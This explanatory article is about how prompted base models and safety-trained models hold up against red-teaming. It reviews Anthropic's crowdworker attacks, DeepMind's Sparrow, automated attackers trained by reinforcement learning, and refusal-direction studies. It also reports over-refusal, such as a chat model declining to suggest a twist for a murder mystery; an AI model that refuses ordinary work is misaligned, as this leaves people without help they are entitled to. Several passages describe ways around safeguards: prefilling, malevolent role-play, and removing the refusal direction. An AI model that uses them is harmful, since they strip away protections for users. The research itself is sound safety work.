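# Harmlessness of prompted base models under red-teaming and misuse

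## Base models, safety prompts and who controls the context

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text. Companies that make assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude build a base model first, then train it further to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Much of this behaviour is possible without the further training, because instructions and sample dialogues placed before a user's question can make a base model answer politely and, at least some of the time, refuse dangerous requests.

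A *prompted base model* is a base model that acts as an assistant only because of such text. A *safety-trained model* is one whose developer has adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it refuses harmful requests. Researchers look for weaknesses in both kinds by *red-teaming*, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output. The results depend heavily on how much of the model's input the attacker can write, because a prompted model's safeguard is part of that input.

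### What a base model does with a question

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses this sequence, called the context, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to maximize the product of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that actually appear, $\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, across a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents.

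That objective doesn't favour answering a question over any other plausible continuation. Because quiz questions often follow one another on web pages, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The book also includes a real output from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there it continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia about 2009.

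OpenAI had the same trouble with GPT-3, the base model it sold to developers from 2020. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might just write more requests of the same sort. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing a pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual failures of base models: repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding background, or answering in a form that people find unhelpful.

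### Making an assistant out of text

The remedy is to give the base model a document whose most likely continuation is a good answer. A template does part of this by putting the question on a line labelled as the user's and ending with the assistant's label on a new line. A transcript like that usually continues with a reply. The labels matter a good deal. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) simulated users by ending the transcript on the user's label, and the base model wrote the user's next message.

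The best-known set of demonstrations is the *HHH prompt* (for helpful, honest and harmless), which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). It contains 14 invented conversations and runs to about 4,600 words. The GitHub user jareddk posted the text in *Train an AI Assistant to Be Helpful and Honest*. The prompt opens with a short description of a polite, knowledgeable and humble assistant. In the first conversation, somebody asks whether salt matters when cooking spaghetti. The assistant checks that they mean salting the water, explains the usual reason for it, admits to being unsure when the person doubts the answer, and suggests cooking two small pots and tasting the difference. After 14 such conversations, the model is likely to answer a new question in the same manner. The software cuts the output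 off when the model generates the label for the human's next turn, since otherwise the model would go on to write both sides of the conversation.

Two of the researchers wrote the prompt quickly and did not tune it to any test. The assistant never refuses a dangerous request in the prompt's conversations, and the opening describes an assistant that doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. Askell and colleagues still saw models avoid harmful behaviour with this prompt, which raises the question of where those refusals come from.

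Later prompts are shorter and more explicit. URIAL, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses general instructions and three worked examples, totaling 1,011 tokens. One of the examples is a *safety demonstration*, in which the assistant declines a harmful request. A user wants to hurt a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy, names the ethical problem and proposes something constructive. Methods like these, which make a base model behave as an assistant without changing its weights, are called *tuning-free alignment*.

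Base models vary in how much prompting they need because, since about 2023, their pretraining data may include synthetic dialogues and filtered text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template and had another model judge whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model. They suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. A template can also lower performance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with one designed for a DeepSeek model.

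### The training methods

Running a 4,600-word prompt with every question is wasteful. With *context distillation*, the developer avoids this by training the model to give, without the prompt, the same probabilities that the original model gives with it. Training minimises $D_{KL}(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X))$, where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

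Distilling a prompt into a model differs from training on the prompt itself. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context assigns a very high probability to 64 coming next, whereas a model trained on the list learns that such lists exist and does not predict 64 straight away. Distillation had close to the same effect as the prompt, though human raters still preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time. Distillation changes the weights, so a distilled model is no longer strictly a base model, but everything it learns in the process comes from the prompt.

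*Supervised fine-tuning* continues next-token training on example conversations. Developers usually count only the assistant's tokens in the loss, so the model learns to write replies, not questions.

A *preference model*, also called a reward model, takes a conversation and a reply and outputs a single score $r$. It is trained on pairs of replies in which a person has marked the better one. The standard version models the probability that a person prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ as $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when $a$ scores two points higher than $b$.

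*Rejection sampling* uses the preference model as a filter. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had a prompted model write 16 replies to each message and showed the user only the two that scored as least harmful. The prompted model's weights do not change. Lambert calls this procedure best-of-N sampling and reserves "rejection sampling" for a method that also fine-tunes the model on the selected replies, so the term may mean something different in newer work.

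*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the same scores to train the model. The model writes replies, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy examples one token at a time, RLHF uses scores for whole replies and also teaches the model which replies to avoid.

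Ganguli and colleagues compared an RLHF model and a rejection-sampling model with a prompted model and a "plain" one. Even the plain model had one sample conversation in its context, because a model with no prompt would hardly keep to the form of a dialogue. The prompted model had fourteen, so comparing these models measures the effect of fourteen demonstrations against one.

### What can happen to a request

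A model can respond to a harmful request with a *refusal*, a coherent reply that declines, or with *harmful compliance*, a reply that gives the person what they asked for in usable form. Base models often respond with *incoherent non-compliance* instead, repeating the question, changing the subject, or producing gibberish. *Over-refusal*, the opposite error to harmful compliance, is the refusal of a harmless request, and tests can detect it only if they include harmless requests. For example, Lin and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b-chat, an RLHF model, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

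The usual measure in red-teaming is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that yield harmful output as judged by people or by another model. It doesn't show how the other attempts failed. A model that declines 95 of 100 harmful requests and complies with five has the same 5% rate as a model that responds to 95 with nonsense and complies with five. The nonsense may disappear once somebody finds a better way to format the requests.

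Prompt format can greatly change a base model's test results. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format, because the format's special tokens were meaningless to it. A safety test in the same format would have found almost no harm. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), six of eight base models scored zero on a test of tool use until the researchers rewrote the conversations as plain text. The other two, both Qwen3.5 models, could already handle the chat format.

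*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reviews the criteria used by automatic judges and finds that some cover only whether the output is unsafe, while more recent ones also cover whether it is relevant and useful. At least one judge labels an irrelevant answer "safe", so a low harm score can reflect a failure to answer rather than a refusal. Finer labels help separate these cases. The judge in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has separate categories for gibberish and for replies that neither refuse nor do harm, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports harmfulness, coherence and refusal rate separately. For a base model, a low harm score is good evidence of safety only if the refusal rate is high and the same model, in the same format, gives sensible answers to harmless questions.

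Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to be helpful, so a capable model can also look safe for a poor reason.

### Who controls the context

Adversaries differ in how much they control, and it is useful to have names for the main cases.

The *chat user* writes only their own turns. The host (whoever runs the model) has put a fixed prompt before the conversation, and the chat user can neither see nor edit it. The 324 crowdworkers who red-teamed models for Ganguli and colleagues were chat users. They typed into a chat window and did not know which of the four kinds of model was replying. All of the host's safeguards stay in place, but the user's turns enter the same context as the safety prompt, and a base model predicts the next token from the whole context.

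The *context writer* can write everything the model reads, including the instructions, the assistant's supposed earlier replies and the first words of its next reply. Writing those first words is called *prefilling*. The model's host decides how much of this control a customer gets. OpenAI gave early GPT-3 customers roughly all of it, since they steered the model with their own text prompts. Chat interfaces can give customers part of it. For example, Anthropic lets developers send earlier assistant messages that they wrote themselves. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* also once recommended prefilling as a way to control the format of an answer, but some Anthropic models now return an error when developers try it.

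Whoever writes the context can omit a safety prompt, but the host's safeguards outside the context still apply. For example, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) lists reviews of customers' applications, content filters and monitoring for misuse.

The *weight holder* has a copy of the model and runs it on their own machines. Anyone can become one if the developer releases an *open-weight model*, whose parameters are free to download. A weight holder has no filter or monitoring to get past, can draw as many samples as they can pay for, and can train the model further. A developer may publish a safety prompt along with the weights, but whoever downloads them decides whether to use it.

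| Safeguard | Chat user | Context writer | Weight holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt and demonstrations | Stays | Gone | Gone |
| Filters, monitoring and rejection sampling run by the host | Stays | Stays | Gone |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Stays | Stays, but prefilling can skip the opening of a refusal | Stays until the holder retrains the model |
| Harmful knowledge kept out of the training data | Stays | Stays, unless the user supplies the knowledge in the context | As for the context writer, and the holder can also train it in |

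"Stays" means that the adversary cannot remove the safeguard, though the safeguard may still fail. The two kinds of model differ in the row for trained refusals. A safety-trained model keeps some resistance in every column. A base model has had no such training, so once its prompt is gone, only the host's own checks constrain a context writer. A weight holder faces only the limits of the model's abilities and any habit of refusing that the model picked up from its pretraining text.

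## How prompted models fared against human red teams

The first evidence that a prompt could make a base model safer came from fixed tests, which give every model the same inputs, chosen in advance. In 2021, Askell and colleagues found that the HHH prompt reduced the toxicity of Anthropic's models, and that larger models benefited more. The following year, Ganguli and colleagues had hundreds of people attack models from the same family in conversation, and found that models given the full prompt did no better than models given a single sample conversation.

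### The toxicity test of 2021

Askell and colleagues drew 1,000 sentence openings, half labeled "toxic" and half "non-toxic", from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000. For each opening, a model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and an automatic detector scored each one for toxicity from 0 to 1. The main result is the average of these scores.

Without a prompt, average toxicity rose with model size for both kinds of opening. The HHH prompt lowered toxicity and seemed to reverse the trend, so that larger prompted models wrote less toxic text than smaller ones. After toxic openings, the bigger reductions began at about 12 billion parameters. Context-distilled models behaved much like prompted ones at that size. Askell and colleagues saw similar gains on their own harmlessness test and attributed them to larger models being better at picking up an implied framing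 from the context.

The prompted models had another advantage in this test besides the fourteen sample conversations. They were given each sentence opening inside a short dialogue in which a user asked for a non-toxic way to finish the sentence and the assistant began its answer by promising a harmless one. The unprompted models were given only the opening. The drop in toxicity therefore combines the effect of the HHH prompt with the effect of asking for non-toxic text, which an attacker would not do.

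The averages also depended on other choices. When the software let a prompted model write the user's next message, the model typically wrote a thank-you, and after toxic openings these thank-yous lowered the score by more than the prompt itself did. The researchers blocked the user's label to remove this effect. When they looked at the worst of the 25 continuations for each opening instead of the average, the prompt helped only the larger models after toxic openings and made the smaller ones worse.

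### Anthropic's red-team experiment

Ganguli and colleagues collected their attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. They asked the workers to get the assistant to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and suggested some topics, but let them choose their own methods.

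Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. The conversation usually lasted one to four turns. After every message the interface showed two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. The researchers did not define "harmful". At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Most ratings were at the ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4, and workers reported succeeding about 35% of the time.

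The software assigned workers at random to models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in the four types described in the previous section: plain (one sample conversation), prompted (fourteen), rejection sampling (the best two of 16 replies) and RLHF. The dataset contains 38,961 attacks. The 52B prompted model received 17,739 of them, because the researchers needed those conversations to train the preference model. Each of the other eleven combinations of type and size received between 1,151 and 3,081.

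The preference model also supplied a second measure of success. It scored every reply by the assistant in light of the conversation up to that point, and the researchers kept the lowest score:

$$h_{\min} = \min_{i}\; r(m_i \mid u_1, m_1, \dots, u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the worker's $i$-th message, $m_i$ is the assistant's reply to it, and $r$ is the preference model's score. A lower score means a more harmful reply, so $h_{\min}$ is the score of the most harmful reply in the conversation.

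The prompted models were about as easy to attack as the plain ones on both measures. Ganguli and colleagues called this surprising given the earlier toxicity result. At 52B, where prompting had a large benefit in the toxicity test, the plain model was less harmful than the prompted one on the minimum harmlessness score.

Size made little difference to the plain, prompted and rejection-sampling models. The RLHF models' harmlessness scores improved steadily with size, and at 52B they matched those of rejection sampling. But the workers' ratings show no clear trend with size for any type of model. The well-known finding that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow therefore depends on the preference model's scores.

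The workers found rejection-sampling models the hardest to attack, and no other type had a higher harmlessness score at any model size. Neither these models nor the RLHF models were reliable. In one published example, a rejection-sampling model went along with harmful questions at first and began to demur only as the requests got worse. In another, an RLHF model gave helpful-sounding but invented information for a while before refusing.

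Anthropic released the attacks, so others could count them differently. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, sorted all the conversations by harmlessness score and counted how many from each type of model fell into the most harmful and most harmless fifths. If type made no difference, each type would have about 20% of its conversations in each fifth. The percentages below are these counts divided by the number of attacks on each type.

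| Model type | Attacks | In the most harmful fifth | In the most harmless fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,152 | 1,401 (27%) | 361 (7%) |
| Prompted | 21,957 | 6,211 (28%) | 1,385 (6%) |
| RLHF | 7,871 | 158 (2%) | 3,580 (45%) |
| Rejection sampling | 3,981 | 22 (0.6%) | 2,467 (62%) |

The rows for plain and prompted models are almost identical, while those for the other two types look very different from them. The counts pool three model sizes, which matters little for plain and prompted models because their scores barely changed with size. It matters more for RLHF, where the 2% figure averages small models that did worse and a large one that did better.

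### How much the scores can bear

The table's harmlessness scores come from a preference model that was also used to produce two of the four model types. RLHF trained its models to score well on this preference model, and rejection sampling used it to pick the replies that workers saw. Both types were therefore bound to score well, and any harmful replies that fooled the preference model would be scored as harmless. The workers' ratings don't have this problem. They confirm that rejection sampling made attacks harder, but give less support to the idea that RLHF models improve with size.

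The comparison between plain and prompted models is more reliable, because neither type was exposed to the preference model before the test and the human ratings agree with the scores. The odd result at 52B is harder to interpret. The preference model was trained on the 52B prompted model's replies, so it may have detected that model's faults better than the plain model's. This is only a guess, and Ganguli and colleagues offer no explanation.

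Another weakness of the human ratings is that people disagreed about what counted as a success. Reviewers rated 500 attacks on the 52B prompted model and 500 on the 52B RLHF model, using the same scale as the attackers, with three reviewers for each attack. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. This much noise is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from the prompt, but it may have hidden a modest one.

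About 50 workers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. Some were far more effective than others, and some saved time by filling in the same template repeatedly. These workers could have skewed the comparison if they had happened to get one type of model more often. The researchers checked for this with a regression that gave each worker a separate baseline and accounted for the recruitment site and how harmful the worker's stated plan was, and the main results held.

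The experiment provides much less evidence about dangerous technical knowledge. The most common topics in a sample of 1,000 attacks were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Some workers asked about explosives or drugs, but the researchers doubted that they could tell a working answer from one that only sounded plausible. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python.

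Crowdworkers also missed a class of attack that Anthropic's staff found when they tested the RLHF model informally. Staff got harmful output by asking the model to play a malevolent character, which exploited its training to be helpful. This attack doesn't appear in the released dataset. The RLHF figures therefore measure resistance to paid crowdworkers who spent a few minutes on each conversation, and a more persistent or inventive attacker would have done better.

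Some of the attacks counted as being on prompted models were probably on distilled ones. Ganguli and colleagues also trained context-distilled versions, which imitate the prompted model without needing the prompt, and Burden and colleagues label the whole group "context distillation". The experiment is therefore not a pure test of prompting, but this is unlikely to change the overall result because the two versions had behaved similarly in the toxicity test.

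All of these models were also trained before synthetic dialogues were commonly added to pretraining data. A newer base model may have been trained on many more refusals than Anthropic's models were, so the same fourteen conversations could affect it differently.

### What the filter added

Rejection sampling only filtered the prompted model's replies, yet it made the system much harder to attack. The prompted model must therefore already have been able to write an acceptable reply to most of the attacks, but didn't do so often enough.

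Some arithmetic shows why choosing among samples is so powerful. Suppose that half of a model's possible replies to some message are harmless. If the worker sees two replies at random, both are harmless only a quarter of the time. Among 16 samples, the chance of finding fewer than two harmless ones is

$$\frac{1 + 16}{2^{16}} \approx 0.00026,$$

or about one in 3,900. A filter that always recognized harmless replies would almost never have to show the worker a bad one. The real preference model made mistakes, and some messages probably drew harmful replies nearly every time, so actual performance fell short of this.

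The result should be credited to the preference model rather than to prompting, because the safety training in effect took place in that second model. The preference model had learned from thousands of human judgements about which replies were harmful, most of which came from successful and failed attacks on the 52B prompted model. It was also as large as the model it was filtering, so a "52B" rejection-sampling system really had 104 billion parameters. This can work well for a company that runs both models on its own servers, but it requires generating 16 replies for each turn. RLHF moves most of that extra computation into training and needs only one reply per turn.

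Ganguli and colleagues thought that the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive. They had trained the preference model on judgements of helpfulness as well as harmlessness, partly to prevent this, but a vague answer is still a safe choice when the filter picks the two least objectionable replies out of 16. The attacks don't measure how much less useful the models became, because workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour and had little reason to ask for ordinary help.

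### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind also tested a prompted model and a safety-trained one against human attackers at about the same time. Its *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) introduced Sparrow, a research chatbot built on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model. DeepMind first turned Chinchilla into a chatbot by prompting it. The prompt described what Sparrow does, how it behaves and what it can look up, and then gave an example conversation.

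DeepMind wrote 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow, including rules against threats, hateful comments and pretending to be human. Participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking them, and DeepMind used their conversations to train a "rule model" that detects violations. It then used reinforcement learning to reward Sparrow for following the rules and giving answers that people preferred.

After this training, participants still got Sparrow to break a rule in 8% of the conversations in which they tried. According to DeepMind, the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the baseline at 20%, or 2.5 times Sparrow's rate. By either figure, training cut the rate of violations by more than half.

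This result supports one part of Anthropic's finding, that models trained on human feedback resist attackers better than prompted ones. It doesn't rely on Anthropic's preference model, because it uses another company's model and counts broken rules. It doesn't show whether the prompt itself helped, since that would require a comparison with Chinchilla under a shorter prompt or none. The 8% also can't be compared with Anthropic's figures, because DeepMind's rules forbid some behavior that few of Anthropic's crowdworkers would have counted as harm, such as a chatbot claiming to have a human body.

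Sparrow also shows that a model can improve against attackers while getting slightly worse on a fixed test. On Winogender, a set of sentences that tests for gender stereotypes, a score of 0 means balanced answers and 1 means every answer reinforces a stereotype. Sparrow scored 0.10 and Chinchilla 0.06. Sparrow's rules included one against stereotypes, yet training seems to have made its answers slightly more stereotyped.

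### Why fixed tests and human attackers disagreed

Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts were less adversarial than a person in conversation. That probably explains much of the difference between the two Anthropic studies' results, but the studies also compared different things.

The toxicity test compared the full HHH prompt with no prompt. In the red-team experiment, the plain model already had one sample conversation, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding thirteen more. The first conversation may account for most of the prompt's effect. Askell and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether replies from models with one or fourteen conversations were more helpful and honest. The workers preferred the one-conversation version 47% of the time for the 52B model and 44% for the 12B model, so the additional thirteen made only a small difference.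 These comparisons did not measure harmlessness, but they make the lack of a gap between the plain and prompted models less puzzling.

The studies also measured different things. The toxicity detector checked 20-token fragments for offensive language. A polite plan for cheating a business partner would pass, but a crowdworker could count it as a successful attack. Among the five most common topics, attacks seeking unethical but non-violent behaviour succeeded relatively often. A prompt that makes an assistant polite should therefore do well on the detector's test even if the assistant will still help with almost anything.

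The number of chances an attacker gets may contribute to the disagreement, but it can't be the main reason. With two replies per turn and four turns, a worker sees eight replies. If each is harmless 80% of the time and the outcomes are independent, all eight are harmless in only $0.8^8 \approx 17\%$ of conversations. But Ganguli and colleagues also averaged the harmlessness scores over each conversation instead of taking the minimum, and their results did not change significantly.

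An attacker can still choose and revise the input. A fixed test estimates the average harm $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)]$, where $D$ is a set of inputs chosen beforehand and $h(x)$ is the expected harm of the model's reply to input $x$. An attacker who can see the replies drops the inputs that fail and keeps varying those that work, and so moves towards $\max_x h(x)$. A safety prompt can substantially lower the average by improving replies to ordinary inputs and still leave the worst cases as bad as before.

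An attacker gains a further advantage as the conversation continues, because the model's own replies are added to the context after the prompt. Once the attacker gets one bad reply, the context contains an example of a badly behaved assistant, much closer to the next reply than the prompt's fourteen examples of good behavior.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model hold whole conversations with a chatbot made by prompting Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters. Once the chatbot had written an offensive reply, it tended to write more of them, and the researchers recommended ending such conversations as early as possible.

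The Anthropic data are at least consistent with this. Burden and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in each conversation by summing the negative log-probability that another language model assigned to each of the attacker's messages, $\sum_i -\log p(u_i \mid h_{i-1})$, where $h_{i-1}$ is everything before message $u_i$. Harmful conversations tended to be longer and to score higher on this measure for all four types of model, though the rejection-sampling group had only 22 harmful cases. A simple classifier using only length and the effort score could often tell harmful from harmless conversations with the plain and prompted models, but did less well with RLHF models. Part of the pattern is automatic, however, because each conversation's harm score is that of its worst reply, and a longer conversation has more replies that could be the worst.

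Perez and colleagues also ran the most direct test of what an adaptive attacker can do, because they changed the attacker but kept the chatbot, its prompt and the offensiveness classifier the same. They first had a copy of Gopher write 500,000 questions to open a conversation, with no instruction to cause trouble. The classifier judged 3.7% of the prompted chatbot's replies (18,444) offensive. They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for questions that drew replies the classifier found more offensive. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%.

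The trained attacker repeatedly exploited one weak spot, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. The researchers could limit this repetition by penalizing the attacker for straying too far from the original question-writer. Under a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied, and about as likely to draw an offensive reply, as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. Testing the chatbot only on the first 500,000 questions would have suggested that its prompt kept it inoffensive more than 96% of the time. The study did not run the same attacks on an unprompted or safety-trained Gopher, so it shows how much a better attacker gains against a prompted model but not how much more effective the attacks would have been without the prompt.

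## Where a base model's refusals come from

The text that base models learn from includes many refusals. Librarians explain that they can't give out a borrower's address, forum members tell strangers that they won't help with something illegal, and characters in novels turn down criminal proposals. A model trained to predict such text learns that a refusal can follow a harmful request. How likely a refusal is depends on who seems to be answering, since a polite assistant refuses more requests than a gangster's henchman does.

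A prompt therefore only has to set up a conversation in which a refusal is a likely next step, and doesn't have to teach the base model to refuse. This would explain how Anthropic's HHH prompt could lead to refusals without containing an example of one. If the explanation is right, base models should also refuse some harmful requests without any safety prompt.

### Refusal rates without a safety prompt

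Base models can refuse harmful requests, though many researchers assumed that refusal came only from later training. Andy Arditi and colleagues wrote in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". Later that year, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tested this on three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%.

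Prompt format mattered here too. When prompted in its own chat format, Gemma mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense, so the researchers changed the format's labels. For LLaMA 1, they left out the description of a polite assistant that normally opens prompts to its chat version, Vicuna. Counting stock phrases misses refusals that are worded differently, and the researchers warned that small edits to the template can change the refusal rates a lot.

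Later measurements vary widely. Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, put 200 harmful requests directly to the base and chat versions of three newer models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used 100 requests from another collection, and Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, used a third collection.

| Base model | Refusal rate | Chat version's rate | Measured by |
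|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96% | Peng and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 98% | Du and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | not given | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | not given | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 15.6% | not given | Yu and colleagues |

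Two groups tested Llama-3.1-8B, and it refused more than twice as often in one test as in the other. The groups used different requests, and their formats and ways of counting refusals may also have differed. A base model's refusal rate in one test is therefore a poor guide to how often it will refuse in another setting. The gap between Qwen3.5-9B and the other two models in the same test is better evidence of a real difference between models.

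A base model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave three base models 250 harmless requests designed to look suspicious. Qwen3-8B refused 17.2% of them, Llama-3.1-8B 6.0% and Gemma-2-9B 0.4%. They also tested the models on 420 harmful prompts, some of them disguised. Qwen gave harmful answers to 33.3% of these, Llama to 65.5% and Gemma to 72.1%. Qwen's base model already shows the trade-off developers struggle with when they train assistants.

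### Finding refusal inside a model

Refusal rates measure only how often models refuse. Researchers use a *refusal direction* to study whether a base model and its chat version refuse by the same internal process.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token position as a list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use and update. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, each activation has 2,048 numbers. An activation is a vector, so it has a direction and a length.

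To find the refusal direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. They record the activation at one layer and one token position, average it over each set, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{\text{harmful}}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x_j^{\text{harmless}})$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$. Features that vary within both sets, such as topic or length, tend to average out, leaving the typical difference between a harmful instruction and a harmless one. Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of instructions. Du and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed a candidate direction at every layer and position, and kept the most effective one.

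The vector $r$ might merely accompany refusal without causing it, so the next step is to intervene. Adding it to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, should make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful ones:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The product $h \cdot \hat r$ measures how far the activation points in the refusal direction. Subtracting the activation's component in that direction leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers usually add the vector only at the layer where they found it, but remove it at every layer.

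Both interventions work very well on chat models. Arditi and colleagues found such a refusal direction in 13 chat models. Du and colleagues found that removing the direction from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 100%.

Arditi and colleagues also looked for the chat models' refusal directions in the corresponding base models. Much as in the chat models, activations pointed in the refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. They concluded that safety training reuses an existing representation. Kissane and colleagues then added a refusal direction, taken from either the base model or its chat version, to the base models' activations, which made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen 1.5 and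 Gemma 2 base models, which shows that the refusals of at least those two models depended on it.

### Why LLaMA 1 was different

Meta collected LLaMA 1's web data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the model's refusals can't have come from ChatGPT conversations posted online. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike those of the newer models. Vicuna, for example, gave long, moralizing explanations.

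Adding a refusal direction to LLaMA 1 increased refusals, but the direction taken from LLaMA 1's own activations often led to what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims not to understand the request or not to know how to do it. Removing the direction from LLaMA 1 did not stop it from refusing. In Vicuna, removing the direction taken from Vicuna itself stopped refusals, but removing the one taken from LLaMA 1 did not.

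One possible explanation is that LLaMA 1 learned several kinds of refusal from ordinary web text, where people turn down requests because they lack the knowledge, time or permission. If those refusals depend on different internal features, removing one direction would leave the others in place. ChatGPT's refusals are much more uniform, and a model that has read many of them might represent refusal more simply. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the request, and Kissane and colleagues could not separate the effect of its older data from the effect of its lower ability.

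Admitting ignorance and declining to do harm may be related inside base models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from matched controls also helped distinguish knowledge refusals from their own controls, and transfer in the other direction was weaker. The same pattern appeared in base models and persisted after fine-tuning. This suggests that LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals may be a rough version of what chat models do rather than a separate failure.

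### Chat transcripts and filtered data

Several readers responded to Kissane and colleagues' results by saying that Qwen and Gemma were hardly base models in the traditional sense. According to Alibaba's technical report, Qwen2's pretraining data includes text generated by earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data", and the readers suspected that Qwen 1.5 was similar. Google reported filtering Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, which could make refusals more common relative to compliance. Both models also came out after ChatGPT, so their web data may include copies of its refusals. Some developers now add refusals on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which one speaker declines.

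All these models learned by predicting the next token. The dispute is about what text they were trained on, which matters because a base model trained on assistant transcripts may have picked up its refusals from another model's safety training. ChatGPT learned to refuse from human feedback, people posted its answers online, and the next generation of base models learned to imitate them.

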